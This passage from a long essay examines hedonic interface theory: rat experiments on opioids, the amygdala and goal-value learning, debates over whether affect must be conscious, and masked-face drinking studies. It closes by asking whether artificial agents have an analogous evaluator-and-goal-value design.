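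Some of the rats then went 23 hours without food, while others went only two, as they had in training. Wassum and colleagues next infused either naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, or an inactive fluid into one of the brain regions. Right after the infusion, all the rats received 30 small servings of sugar solution without having to press, and a sensor recorded how fast they licked. The next day, the rats had a four-minute extinction test with no drug.

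| Region that received naloxone | Did hunger increase lick rate? | Did drinking while hungry increase seeking the next day? |
|---|---|---|
| None (inactive fluid) | Yes | Yes |
| Nucleus accumbens shell | No | Yes |
| Ventral pallidum | No | Yes |
| Basolateral amygdala | Yes | No |

With naloxone in either hotspot region, hungry rats licked no faster than nearly full ones, but still learned that the sugar solution was worth more. With naloxone in the amygdala, hungry rats licked faster but did not learn the solution's new value. This double dissociation rules out the possibility that naloxone was too weak to affect one of the two measures.

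The evidence is stronger for the amygdala than for the hotspots. Wassum and colleagues repeated the amygdala experiment with another 26 rats and got the same result. Only 16 rats received infusions in the accumbens and 18 in the pallidum. A statistical comparison only weakly favoured "no increase in licking" over "some increase", by about two to one for the accumbens and three to one for the pallidum. In the pallidum, the test of whether naloxone changed the effect of hunger on licking also fell short of significance.

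In a further experiment, hungry rats received the opioid blocker naloxone in the basolateral amygdala and then worked for sugar solution that they could drink. They pressed normally for about 12 minutes, earning 24 servings on average, and then slowed down. The drug seems to have left the sugar's existing value unchanged but interfered with updating it each time the rat drank. Naloxone in the neighbouring central nucleus had no such effect.

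In 2011, Wassum, Balleine and two co-workers narrowed this down to the mu receptor, one of the three main types of opioid receptor. Blocking it in the basolateral amygdala stopped rats from learning that sugar solution was worth more when they were hungrier, while blocking the other two types had no effect. None of the blockers stopped rats from learning that the solution was worth less when they were less hungry, but a drug that activated mu receptors seemed to weaken this learning. The researchers suggest that a rise in opioid signalling causes the rat to learn that a food has become better, and a fall causes it to learn that the food has become worse. If so, an opiate drug could keep someone's desire for it high even as it becomes less enjoyable, because the drug acts on the receptors involved in learning that something has become more valuable.

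### Where the new value goes

Other experiments have traced how the brain stores a new goal value and uses it later. Parkes and Balleine (2013) trained rats on two actions for two foods, then devalued one food by letting the rats fill up on it just before a choice test. The researchers blocked NMDA receptors, which are needed for much learning, either before the rats filled up or before they chose. Blocking the receptors in the basolateral amygdala disrupted the effect of devaluation only when done before the rats filled up, while blocking them in the gustatory part of the insular cortex disrupted it at either time.

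This suggested that the amygdala sets the value and the insular cortex retrieves it. The brain has both regions on each side, so to check that they worked together, Parkes and Balleine blocked the amygdala on one side while the rats filled up, and then the insular cortex on the opposite side before the test. One side of the brain could therefore learn the new value but not retrieve it, while the other could retrieve values but hadn't learned this one. The rats no longer favoured the action for the food they had not filled up on. Reversing the order of the two infusions left their choices normal. Parkes, Bradfield and Balleine (2015), in *Interaction of insular cortex and ventral striatum*, found that the insular cortex works with the core of the nucleus accumbens so that remembered values guide the choice between actions.

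Malvaez and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct cortical–amygdala projections drive reward value encoding and retrieval*, studied how information about a new value reaches the amygdala. They used a two-lever task like the one from 2009 and measured glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, in the basolateral amygdala. When rats first drank sugar solution while hungry, glutamate rose briefly with each serving, most with the early ones. It did not rise detectably in rats that had already drunk the solution in their current state, even if they were hungry.

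The glutamate seems to mark the difference between what the rat expected and what it got, much like the prediction error in reinforcement learning. If it marked pleasure, we would expect it to persist on later occasions, since sugar solution presumably still tastes good to a hungry rat. However, Malvaez and colleagues recorded from only six rats in each group.

The researchers then tested the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that sends signals to the amygdala. Silencing the input from its lateral part while hungry rats drank stopped them from learning the higher value. Silencing the input from its medial part during drinking had no effect, but silencing it at the test reduced seeking. Silencing either input did not change the rats' lick rate while they drank. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* reports that this cortex also helps mice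 update values after a change in hunger.

Malvaez and colleagues also created a goal value artificially. They made cells in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light, then stimulated those cells' endings in the amygdala whenever a nearly full rat drank sugar solution. The rats licked at their usual rate, but the next day they pressed the seeking lever far more. Stimulation while the rats ate a different food did not have this effect, so the stimulation had not just made them more active or the chamber more attractive.

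The studies disagree on whether the amygdala also helps to retrieve a value. Parkes and Balleine found that rats did not need the amygdala's NMDA receptors at the test, whereas Malvaez and colleagues found that they did. The difference may come from the tasks. Parkes and Balleine's rats chose between two foods after one had lost value, while Malvaez and colleagues' rats worked for a single food that had become more valuable.

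### Does this refute the theory?

Most of these results fit a theory in which the reaction comes first and the amygdala then uses it to set the goal value. When naloxone blocked opioid receptors in the amygdala, the rats still licked faster for the sugar solution but failed to learn its new value. Hedonic interface theory requires a step in which the reaction is used to set the value, but it gives no reason to expect that step to happen in the same part of the brain as the reaction.

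The light experiment is also weaker evidence against hedonic interface theory than it seems. It shows that a goal value can rise without any change in licking, but the researchers produced the rise by stimulating a pathway directly. Pleasure could still be what normally raises the value.

The hotspot results are a more serious problem. With naloxone in the accumbens or pallidum, hunger no longer made rats lick faster, but they still learned that the sugar solution was worth more. If licking measures the reaction that sets the value, the value should not have risen. A step that comes after the reaction cannot explain this result, because the reaction had not changed.

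A defender could reply that naloxone changed how the rats licked without changing how much they enjoyed the drink. There is a parallel in people. According to *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, Korb and colleagues found that an opioid blocker made volunteers smile less while they consumed food rewards but did not change how highly they rated the rewards.

This reply saves the theory but weakens one of Dickinson and Balleine's arguments. They assume that affective experience originates in the reactions of the mouth and face, and they use changes in those reactions to argue that midazolam and ondansetron alter pleasure and disgust. That argument is weaker if the reactions are a poor guide to the affect that sets goal values. Licks are not quite the same as facial movements, though, so repeating the 2009 experiment with full taste reactivity scoring would help.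 If naloxone in a hotspot also abolished the effect of hunger on the facial movements, and the rats still learned the new value, the 2010 version of the theory would be hard to keep.

Wassum and colleagues suggested another arrangement, in which a system elsewhere in the brain sends affective signals separately to the hotspots and to the amygdala. They thought it might lie in the circuits that connect the hypothalamus and brainstem, but had no direct evidence for it. Such a system would explain why drugs that act on the whole brain change reaction and value together, while naloxone in a single region can change one without the other.

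The 2022 version of the theory is compatible with this. Burton and Balleine attribute the movements of the mouth and face to associations between a taste and the central motivational states, and they attribute goal value to the emotional response those states produce. The movements and the goal value would then usually change together because they share a cause, even though the movements do not set the value.

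No one has an independent measure of this emotional response. Burton and Balleine's glossary defines "liking" as a hedonic response that results in changes in goal value. By that definition, liking sets goal values whatever the experiments find. To make the claim testable, researchers would have to identify the response some other way, perhaps as a pattern of activity in the brainstem or amygdala, and then show that goal values change with it when licking does not.

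So the evidence supports a weaker claim than the original. An evaluation of the food on contact sets its goal value, and this evaluation depends on bodily state and responds to drugs that alter nausea and pleasure. The visible reaction to a taste is usually a good sign of the evaluation but probably doesn't cause the goal value.

### Feeling at the moment of choice

If affect sets a goal value, the animal might also need affect to use it. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed something similar in his somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the brain reproduces some of the bodily and emotional effects of its likely outcome, and these steer the person towards or away from the option. On this view, Dickinson still avoids watermelon because the thought of eating it makes him slightly nauseous.

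According to hedonic interface theory, a person who has come to find melon nauseating doesn't need to feel nausea to avoid it, because the low value he has stored for it is enough. An anti-nausea drug should therefore make no difference to whether he looks for a melon. If nausea were keeping him away by acting as a somatic marker, the drug should make him more willing to look for one.

The ondansetron experiments favour hedonic interface theory, since the drug changed the rats' choices only if they received it during re-tasting. Wassum and colleagues found a similar difference with naloxone in the amygdala. The drug stopped rats from learning that sugar solution had become more valuable, but rats that had already learned this pressed just as much when they received naloxone before the test. Wassum and colleagues count this as evidence against Damasio, since the rats could use the value without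 the process that established it.

Neither result rules out every kind of feeling during choice. Ondansetron relieves nausea, but a rat might still feel some other aversion to a drink. Damasio also allows for an "as-if" process, in which the brain simulates a bodily state without producing it in the body. An anti-nausea drug might not affect this process. The insular cortex, which Parkes and Balleine found necessary at the time of choice, receives signals from inside the body as well as signals about taste. Malvaez and colleagues saw glutamate rise in the amygdala just before rats began to press, and larger rises came before longer bouts. The rise could reflect a stored value, a brief emotional reaction to the thought of sugar, or both.

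Dickinson and Balleine claim that a goal value can guide action without affect, not that choices are always free of it. A single clear case would be enough to establish this, and the ondansetron experiments come close to providing one, at least for nausea. Affect could still play a part in other choices. Something in the chamber might remind a rat of a food it has an aversion to and make it feel sick while it is deciding what to do. If the rat is thinking of the food at that moment, the feeling might even lower the food's goal value immediately. The feeling could also gradually strengthen or weaken a habit over many decisions.

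The psychologist Amitai Shenhav takes nearly the opposite view. His affective gradient hypothesis holds that all motivated behaviour follows anticipated affect. In a talk reported by Hadi (2026) in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Shenhav proposed that at each moment a person represents a few possible outcomes, how each would feel, and the actions that would make them more or less likely. The person then moves towards whatever would feel better. Shenhav compares this to a self-driving car, which plans a short distance ahead, acts, and plans again. On his account, a goal is a description of where this process is heading, not a separate thing that starts it.

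Shenhav's main argument is against having two kinds of value. Many theories include a "hot" system that responds emotionally and a "cold" one that calculates. Something would have to decide between them when they conflicted, and it would need its own standard. Shenhav thinks it is simpler to suppose that only the hot system exists. He uses "affect" broadly, for a sense of good or bad that accompanies every perception and is often close to neutral, so most choices would involve no strong emotion.

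He gives the example of walking out in the middle of a talk. Audience members do not normally consider it, but anyone who does immediately feels that it would be terrible. His laboratory calls such possibilities "affective cliffs". In a study by one of his students, people listed their goals for the coming day and rated how good it would be to achieve each one and how bad it would be not to. The second rating was the better predictor of which goals they pursued. This suggests that expected feelings matter to choice, but people could report what they expect to feel without feeling it at the time, so a stored, affect-free value might produce the same ratings.

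At the talk, the philosopher Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement-learning researcher could simply say that the agent's goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav partly agreed, but said the main difference is how much the agent must know in advance. Standard methods assume fixed goals and already learned values for actions, whereas his method needs only a few predicted outcomes and their affect. This brings his position closer to the learning planner, with predicted affect in place of predicted reward. It also means that his disagreement with Dickinson and Balleine is partly about whether a stored prediction of a feeling counts as affect.

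The experiments on incentive learning raise a more specific difficulty for Shenhav's view that people are often wrong about which situation they will end up in, but fairly good at predicting how a given situation would feel. Balleine and Dickinson's rats made the reverse mistake. They knew that pressing led to sugar water but acted as if the sugar water would still taste good. Shenhav could answer that his claim is about people in familiar circumstances, whereas the rats had an aversion they had never experienced.

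He also predicts that a single representation of an outcome will drive both reflexive and goal-directed behaviour. In Balleine's 1992 experiment, the same rats pressed a lever according to the food's old value and pushed through a flap according to its new one. A single representation could produce this only if its prediction differed between the lever and the flap, for example because the rats could smell the food at the flap. Training the rats with an odourless food, or with the same smell at both places, would show whether smell makes the difference.

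## Whether the affective reaction has to be conscious

An animal's response to a food on contact sets the food's goal value. Hedonic interface theory makes two further claims, that the animal consciously feels this response and that the feeling is what changes the value. These claims are easy to confuse because people who go off a food after being sick usually feel disgusted by it and stop wanting it at the same moment. But a rat might feel disgust whenever a goal value falls without the feeling causing the fall, just as an electric motor hums whenever it runs without the hum turning the wheels.

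The claims need different evidence. An experimenter can show that the response sets the goal value by altering the response and seeing what the animal then chooses, as Balleine, Garner and Dickinson did with ondansetron. To show that the animal feels the response, we need some sign of consciousness other than the change in value, and rats can't describe their feelings as people can. It is harder still to show that the feeling itself changes the value. The ideal evidence would be two cases in which the same response occurs with the same strength but is felt in only one, and the goal value changes only in that case.

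Dickinson and Balleine accept that evolution could have used an unfelt signal, so their claim is only about how rats and people actually work. Clear evidence that an unfelt response can reset a goal's value in either species would seriously weaken the claim.

### Butlin's argument from two kinds of aversion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence Concerning Animal Consciousness* describes wide agreement among interested researchers that healthy adult mammals are conscious. If rats feel anything, they probably feel disgust at a food that made them ill. But conscious animals also do a great deal without feeling it, as when people's pupils widen in the dark.

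In the PhilPeople abstract of *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that Dickinson and Balleine's research provides "particularly good evidence of conscious affective experience in rats" because it involves a sophisticated system for choosing goal-directed actions and reveals a contrast between "apparently conscious and unconscious evaluative representations". An evaluative representation is a state that presents something as good or bad. Butlin also starts from such states in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* to explain what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant.

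The experiment with one illness shows such a contrast. The rats' aversion reduced their panel pushing before they re-tasted the sugar water, but it reduced their lever pressing only afterwards. The sugar water was bad for the rats in both conditions, but they could use this in deciding whether to work for it only after they had re-tasted it.

Conscious and unconscious vision differ in a similar way in people. Patients with blindsight, a condition caused by damage to the visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. When asked to guess where a light is, they do better than chance, but they rarely use this information unprompted. If the comparison holds, the aversion that affected only the panel resembles unconscious vision, and the aversion that also affected the lever resembles conscious vision.

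The argument from the rat experiment is better than most arguments for feeling in animals. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, review the case of rainbow trout, which rub their lips against the tank after an injection of acetic acid, eat less, and take fewer precautions against predators. Morphine greatly reduces these effects. A sceptic can still treat each effect as a response to injury that doesn't require feeling. The rat experiment compares two states of similar meaning in the same kind of animal, and consciousness might explain the difference between them.

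In human research this is called the contrastive method. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, point out that it assumes researchers can tell which processing is conscious and can separate consciousness from whatever comes just before or after it in the brain. The first assumption is already a problem with rats. We know the aversion affected how the rats used the panel before it affected how they used the lever, but we have no independent evidence that they felt it only at the later stage.

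The two states also differ in a way unrelated to consciousness. Before re-tasting the sugar water, the rat was disposed to be disgusted by it but had not yet been disgusted. An unfelt reaction would also have occurred only once the rat tasted the drink again.

Panel pushing partly answers this, since the aversion already affected it before re-tasting. But we do not know that the rats felt nothing at the panel. Dickinson felt sick at the sight of the melons in Palermo and still wanted one. If a rat at the panel was in the same position, it had a conscious reaction that did not change its goal value, and the difference between the two aversions is not that one is unconscious and the other conscious. Perhaps the reaction has to occur during the actual tasting, whether or not the animal feels it.

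Felt disgust in rats may simply be the transducer that Dickinson and Balleine describe, but saying so is not evidence that it is. If they are identical, there is no further question of whether the feeling or the mechanism guides action, just as nobody asks whether heat or molecular motion melts butter. But physicists could identify heat with molecular motion because they could measure temperature without knowing anything about molecules. We have no comparable way to measure feelings in rats, so anyone who identifies felt disgust with the transducer has to assume that the transducer is felt.

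### What theories of consciousness imply about the rats

A theory of consciousness might make up for the lack of a direct way to measure it. According to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, the brain consists of specialised systems that mostly work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many of these systems at once, including those for memory, planning and decision-making. Butlin's contrast is roughly what this theory would lead us to expect, since the aversion first affects one kind of behaviour locally and becomes available for planning after the rat tastes the drink.

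However, availability to one planning system is less than a broadcast. The learning planner sends its reward signal along a single channel to its reward model, and few workspace theorists would call that consciousness. To find out whether rats do more, researchers could train them to press one lever after an injection that makes them nauseous and another after a harmless injection. If the rats then pressed the "nauseous" lever after sipping a drink to which they have an aversion, the reaction would be available for a task unrelated to getting the drink. This would strengthen the comparison with a workspace, though it would not prove that the rats felt sick.

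Even then, Browning and Birch point out that global workspace theory does not specify how similar an animal's workspace must be to a human one. The philosopher Peter Carruthers concludes that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious, while Browning and Birch conclude that researchers need new methods.

Higher-order theories can lead to the opposite conclusion about the same lever presses. On these theories, a state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state in the right way. Paul and colleagues report that Carruthers once defended a demanding version on which most animals probably lack conscious experience. A rat's disgust could then reset its goal values without the rat feeling anything. Other higher-order theorists think a much simpler kind of self-representation is enough, which would allow for rats feeling disgust.

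Browning and Birch prefer an approach that does not depend on choosing a theory of consciousness. Birch's facilitation hypothesis is that conscious perception of a stimulus makes a cluster of abilities easier. One is trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that a tone predicts a puff of air to the eye despite a time gap between them. Another is rapid reversal learning, in which an animal adjusts quickly when the rewarded and unrewarded options are swapped. Any one ability is weak evidence of consciousness, since honeybees can learn about smells across a time gap and might do so unconsciously. A large cluster of abilities that depended on one kind of processing would be better evidence.

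Incentive learning could belong to this cluster, but someone would first have to show that people do it better when they feel their reaction to the outcome. The evidence for the other abilities comes mostly from vision, where experimenters can make a picture invisible by showing another immediately after it, a technique called backward masking. Researchers have also used it with macaques to separate two kinds of visual processing. Browning and Birch write that for emotion "there is no equivalent of backward masking".

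### A change in drinking without a reported feeling

The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins thinks that scientists who study animal welfare often find evidence of an affective state and then assume that the animal feels it. That assumption would be safe if all affect were conscious, but Kent Berridge and the psychologist Piotr Winkielman argue that some affect is unconscious. *Unconscious emotion* (Winkielman and Berridge, 2004) describes positive and negative reactions that people cannot detect in themselves but that still influence what they prefer and how much they drink. Winkielman and Berridge also think that the brain systems behind basic affective reactions evolved before those for conscious awareness.

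Their best-known evidence comes from two experiments in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005). In the first, 39 students rated how thirsty they were and then did a task that seemed to be about telling men from women. Each trial showed a cross for 50 milliseconds, then a face for 16 milliseconds, then a neutral face for 400 milliseconds. The students reported the sex of the face they could see.

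For the first eight trials, the hidden faces were neutral too. The students then rated their mood and arousal and received a pitcher of lemon-lime drink, and could pour and drink as much as they liked. Some did the ratings first and others had the drink first. An electronic scale secretly recorded the amounts. In the next eight trials, the hidden faces were all happy, all neutral or all angry, depending on the student. Everyone then gave ratings again and had a drink from a new pitcher. The results below are statistical estimates for students one standard deviation thirstier than average.

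| Measure | Angry faces | Neutral faces | Happy faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount poured | 37 ml | 58 ml | 79 ml |
| Amount drunk | 12 ml | 29 ml | 46 ml |
| Mood, from −5 to 5 | 2.34 | 2.02 | 1.70 |
| Arousal, from −5 to 5 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Thirsty students poured more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones, and drank nearly four times as much. Their reported mood was slightly lower after happy faces, but the difference was not statistically significant. The faces had no reliable effect on students who were not thirsty. In a later test, the students chose which of two faces had flashed on the screen and were right 51.6 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing.

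The second experiment, with 29 students, controlled how much everyone drank. Each student was shown hidden happy or angry faces, then took a single sip and rated the drink. Students who did this immediately said they would pay 37 cents for a can after happy faces and 19 cents after angry ones. Among the thirstier students, the estimates were 38 and 10 cents. Thirsty students also wanted about half a cup more after happy faces but only a sip or two more after angry ones. A questionnaire covering 20 feelings, such as "excited", "hostile" and "nervous", showed no reliable difference.

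The study separates two kinds of unawareness that are easy to confuse. The Winkielman Lab's *Affect, motivation, and awareness* explains that a person can be unaware of the stimulus that causes an affective reaction and also unaware of the reaction itself. The recognition test shows only that the students could not identify the faces. The conclusion that they felt nothing unusual rests on the mood ratings.

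Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist who studies emotion, rejects that conclusion. In *Affective realism*, from *How Emotions Are Made*, she calls "unconscious affect" a misnomer and holds that people feel the affect but do not know where it comes from or how it influences them. Someone might feel slightly better after seeing the smiling faces and mistake that feeling for the drink's appeal.

If the students' moods had changed slightly, we would expect their ratings to move a little in the right direction, but in the first experiment they moved the other way. Winkielman and colleagues also argue that the students should have noticed a reaction strong enough to change their drinking this much. Students who reported more arousal also tended to report a better mood, so the ratings were not just noise. But a question about general mood could easily fail to detect a brief feeling about the drink,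 and Winkielman and colleagues accept that the students' feelings may have changed without the scales detecting it.

A further weakness of the second experiment is that the effect on price appeared only in students who rated the drink straight after seeing the faces. It had disappeared in those who filled in the mood questionnaire first, with prices of 33 and 34 cents. The evidence that the faces changed the price without changing feelings therefore combines prices from one small group with immediate mood reports from another. Psychologists have also come to doubt many findings about hidden stimuli, although some have held up. On balance, the study is fair evidence that people have reactions they do not report, but weaker evidence that they have reactions they do not feel.

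The study by Winkielman and colleagues is also weaker evidence for unconscious "liking" than for unconscious "wanting". The hidden faces changed how much thirsty students drank, how much more they wanted and what they would pay, but did not change how delicious or sweet students found the drink in either experiment where they rated those qualities. Winkielman and colleagues explain this as a change in the drink's power to attract, which is closer to Berridge's concept of "wanting" than to a change in pleasure. Hedonic interface theory is about the reaction to the taste, and the students did not report a difference in that reaction.

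### Drinking now and wanting later

Dickinson and Balleine accept that signals can make an animal eat or drink more without any conscious feeling, but they say that goal values work differently. Drinking from a cup already in your hand is more like a rat's last step towards food than like pressing a lever some distance from the food. So the finding that students drank more after smiling faces does not contradict the theory.

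The effect also seems to have been brief. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that thirst gives the drink a value, which the hidden faces temporarily multiply up or down. For students who were not thirsty, that value would have been close to zero, so multiplying it made little difference. This would explain the results without any change in stored value. The faces might change the learning planner's reward signal for one sip, or simply make the student drink more, without changing the planner's estimate for that drink.

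A later result hints slightly at a more lasting change. After the main test, the students saw another set of hidden faces with the opposite expression, and these had no reliable effect. Winkielman and colleagues suggest that people may get used to such faces, or that a stimulus that has acquired one value resists acquiring the opposite one. If the second explanation is right, an unreported reaction had a lasting effect. But each pitcher in the first experiment contained a different recipe, so that the drink would seem new, and the students never had to choose between actions that had earned different drinks, so we can't tell whether any goal value had changed.

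An older drug experiment comes closer to learned choice. *“Wanting,” “Liking,” and Their Relation to Consciousness* (Anselme and Robinson, 2015) describes how Fischman and Foltin let recovering addicts choose between two buttons, one for an injection of cocaine and the other for salt water. At moderate and high doses, the participants consistently chose cocaine and reported its effects. At the lowest dose, 4 milligrams, they reported no more feeling than with salt water, and their heart and blood pressure did not respond. They still pressed the cocaine button more often, and they thought they had tried both options equally.

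Here people's choices depended on an outcome whose effect they apparently did not notice, and this continued over repeated choices, not just for the next few minutes. This threatens hedonic interface theory more than the masked faces do. However, cocaine acts directly on the brain's dopamine system, so it may strengthen a habit of pressing one button without giving the drug a goal value. A devaluation test could show whether the choices depend on habit or on a goal value.

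Anselme and Robinson also admit a gap in the case for unconscious motivation. They cite evidence that "wanting" and "liking" can occur without the conscious forms, but no evidence that the conscious forms can occur without "wanting" and "liking". They conclude that unconscious processes might explain all the current data. Alternatively, a conscious feeling might always include the unconscious process and add something to it, and changing a goal value might depend on what the feeling adds.

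### Learning without awareness

Most experiments on learning in people don't settle the question, because they concern awareness of something other than the feeling. Pober's *Non-Experiential Evaluation* describes an experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which people performed a task for money, and each possible reward flashed up too briefly for them to be aware of the amount. Larger amounts produced more sweating and more activity in the ventral pallidum, one of the regions that contain Berridge's "hedonic hotspots". The experiment shows that an unseen reward can increase motivation, but not that anyone learned a new goal value from it.

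Pessiglione and colleagues (2008) tested whether people can learn from symbols they cannot consciously see. In each round, a masked symbol flashed up, and participants decided whether to take a gamble. They then saw whether they had won or lost money. Over many rounds, they came to gamble more on the symbols that brought wins than on those that brought losses. Skora and colleagues (2021) ran similar experiments and found no such learning when the symbols were masked. Browning and Birch accordingly count instrumental conditioning among the abilities that conscious perception helps.

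In both studies, the researchers hid only the symbol. Participants could see their winnings and feel pleased about them. If Skora and colleagues are right, people have to see a symbol to learn what to do when it appears, but it does not follow that they have to enjoy the win. The 2008 result would not show that people can learn from unfelt pleasure either, because the pleasure may have been fully conscious.

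Other studies hide the relation between the signal and the outcome while leaving both visible. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because it has appeared with something pleasant or unpleasant. An influential 2001 study showed such pairs among many other pictures and words, and reported that people's attitudes changed even if they had not noticed the pairs. Moran and colleagues (2021) repeated the study in several laboratories with 1,478 participants. When they excluded people who counted as aware by the original study's criterion, they found a small effect. When they used three other criteria for awareness, they found none. This kind of learning may therefore require people to notice the pairing, but again the participants could see the pleasant pictures and feel whatever the pictures made them feel.

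When a rat re-tastes sugar water, it can perceive the drink, and its reaction occurs at the same time. So the human evidence bears on the theory mainly by analogy. If people needed awareness for every kind of learning about value, it would be less surprising if they also needed to feel the reaction. The results so far are too mixed, and too indirectly related to felt affect, to be strong evidence.

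### Whether reward learning evolved before feeling

The philosopher Walter Veit argues in *A Philosophy for the Science of Animal Consciousness* (2023) that consciousness began as affect. In the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago, animals acquired complex bodies that could move in many ways. Such an animal has to weigh food against predators and the dangers of different places, so it needs to rank its options on a common scale. Veit thinks feelings of good and bad first evolved to provide that scale. This resembles Cabanac's idea that pleasure is a common currency.

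Pober accepts that early animals needed a common scale but denies that the scale had to be conscious. Unconscious affect, as in the masked-face study, could also provide one. Pober assumes that conscious affect is more complex and uses more resources, in which case evolution should have favoured unconscious affect. A second alternative is reward learning. Much of it is unconscious, and unlike affect, it can store a value for later use. An animal with feelings but no stored values could not use yesterday's relief from hunger to decide where to go today.

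Dickinson and Balleine can agree with the point about storage, since their theory leaves storage to goal values. But they still have to meet the demand Pober makes of Veit, which is to show what an animal gains from feeling the values on a common scale, beyond what it gains from having the scale.

The argument from the resources that conscious affect requires is less convincing. Pober compares unconscious affect to blindsight and gives it the same functional role as conscious affect. But people with blindsight make much poorer use of what they detect than sighted people do. If unconscious affect is limited in the same way, it might make an animal approach a drink without making the drink's value available to its planning system. That is close to Butlin's contrast, and it could explain why conscious affect evolved despite the resources it requires. The masked-face study can't show that the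 roles are the same, since it tested only immediate effects. Pober says that students in the second experiment rated the drink higher after happy faces, but their ratings of how delicious it was did not change, so even the immediate effects differed from those of ordinary enjoyment.

Pober argues that reward learning could have existed before pleasure, though someone might object that a reward just is something pleasant. The learning system could take its input from an unconscious reaction, and the learning planner shows that such a system can work. But the order of evolution does not settle what feeling does in rats now. Feathers probably evolved before flight, and birds now use them to fly. Similarly, a system for learning rewards could have worked without feeling for millions of years and later come to depend on felt affect for updating goals.

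### A test with unfelt reactions

None of this evidence comes from an experiment that would decide the matter. Researchers would have to produce an unfelt hedonic reaction while people taste a drink, then test whether the reaction changes what those people later work for. They could do this by combining methods from the experiments on masked faces and on re-tasting.

On the first day, thirsty volunteers would learn that a left button earns one unfamiliar drink and a right button earns another that they like equally. On the second day, with the buttons out of reach, they would sip each drink while doing the task with faces. Hidden happy faces would accompany one drink and hidden angry faces the other. On the third day, the volunteers would choose between the buttons in an extinction test, with no faces or drinks.

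As an invented example, suppose the learning planner starts with an estimate of 6 for each drink, and the hidden faces raise the reward signal for one to 8 and lower it for the other to 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, one sip of each changes the estimates to 7 and 5. Under the softmax rule with β at 1, the planner then chooses the button for the first drink about 88 per cent of the time, whether or not the volunteers felt any difference. Hedonic interface theory, by contrast, predicts no preference if the faces changed nothing that the volunteers felt.

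A lack of preference on the third day would be hard to interpret alone. The faces might not have produced any reaction, so the researchers would need to show that volunteers drank more of one drink than the other on the second day. The reaction might also have been too weak to change a stored value. To rule this out, the researchers would need another group who feel their reaction and whose immediate drinking changes by the same amount. The hedonic interface theory would gain real support if both groups drank more of one drink on the second day but only the group that felt the reaction preferred one on the third.

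Hidden pictures that produce conscious feelings might be a better choice for the second group than visible faces. Winkielman and colleagues cite a study in which very brief gory scenes within a film affected how people felt. With such pictures, both groups would be unaware of what they had been shown, and only one would notice a change in feeling. The experimenters would have to match the reactions for unpleasantness as well as strength, which would probably take several attempts. Simply letting the second group see the faces would not work, because it would change awareness of the face as well as awareness of the feeling. Earlier research that Winkielman and colleagues review also found that emotional expressions influenced people's judgements of other pictures when hidden but not when visible.

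Measuring the feelings may also disrupt the effect. In the second masked-face experiment, the effect on price vanished in students who first filled in a long questionnaire. To check for this, some volunteers could give one quick rating of the drink and their own mood after each sip, while others give none. If both groups later make the same choices, the ratings did not disrupt the effect. The researchers should also let some volunteers fill up on one drink before the final test, to check that volunteers choose the buttons for the sake of the drinks.

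The masked-face study included an unreported reaction but no later choice, and the cocaine study included repeated choices but no test of goal value. An experiment could combine the two designs with existing technology. If an unfelt reaction changed later choices as much as a felt one, people would not need to feel their reactions to update their goals, and the main reason for thinking that rats need to feel theirs would be gone.

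The opposite result would favour Dickinson and Balleine without quite proving them right. Paul and colleagues warn that brain activity that makes a reaction conscious is hard to separate from the consciousness itself. The same activity might both produce the feeling and update the goal value. That explanation would still be much closer to hedonic interface theory than the learning planner is, because it would tie changes in goal value to the conditions under which people feel something. To extend it to rats, researchers would have to find those conditions in a rat's brain while the rat re-tastes a drink, and check that the drink's goal value changes only when they are present.

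## Whether artificial agents have anything like this interface

Engineers can read an artificial agent's code and record every number it computes, so they can look directly for parts that experimenters have to infer in a rat. Leaving consciousness aside, hedonic interface theory describes a design with four features:

1. An evaluator judges outcomes, and the planner cannot inspect how it reaches its verdicts.
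2. The evaluator gives a verdict only when the agent makes contact with an outcome.
3. The agent stores the verdict as a goal value and uses it in later planning.
4. The verdict varies with an internal need, such as thirst.

The learning planner in the example of the three thirsty agents has all four features, but it is hypothetical. Most working systems lack an internal need, though an engineer could easily add one by making a robot's reward for reaching a charger depend on how low its battery is. The other three features depend more on how the agent learns and chooses.

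### Butlin's conditions and cases

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks what a system would need, apart from consciousness, to have valenced experiences (ones that feel good or bad). Philosophers disagree about whether a pleasant experience represents something as good or amounts to a command such as "more of this!". Butlin thinks we can agree on what the experience does without settling this disagreement.

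On Butlin's account, a valenced experience picks out something present or imagined, such as an action, a stimulus or a state of affairs, and motivates an action that implies an evaluation of that thing. Someone who stops touching a bruise treats the touching as bad, and someone who backs away from a rearing cobra treats the cobra as bad. But a driver who turns left at a junction out of habit isn't evaluating the junction. The motivation can also work through learning, by making a person less likely to repeat what they just did. Butlin suggests, more tentatively, that the experience feeds further cognition instead of causing an action directly. Consciousness is a separate requirement, so a system could meet all the other conditions without feeling anything.

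If a rat feels disgust when it tastes sugar water again, the disgust meets these conditions because it concerns the drink in the rat's mouth and lowers a goal value that the rat's planning then uses. But the conditions are looser than the checklist, because they don't require contact with an outcome, a lasting goal value or an internal need.

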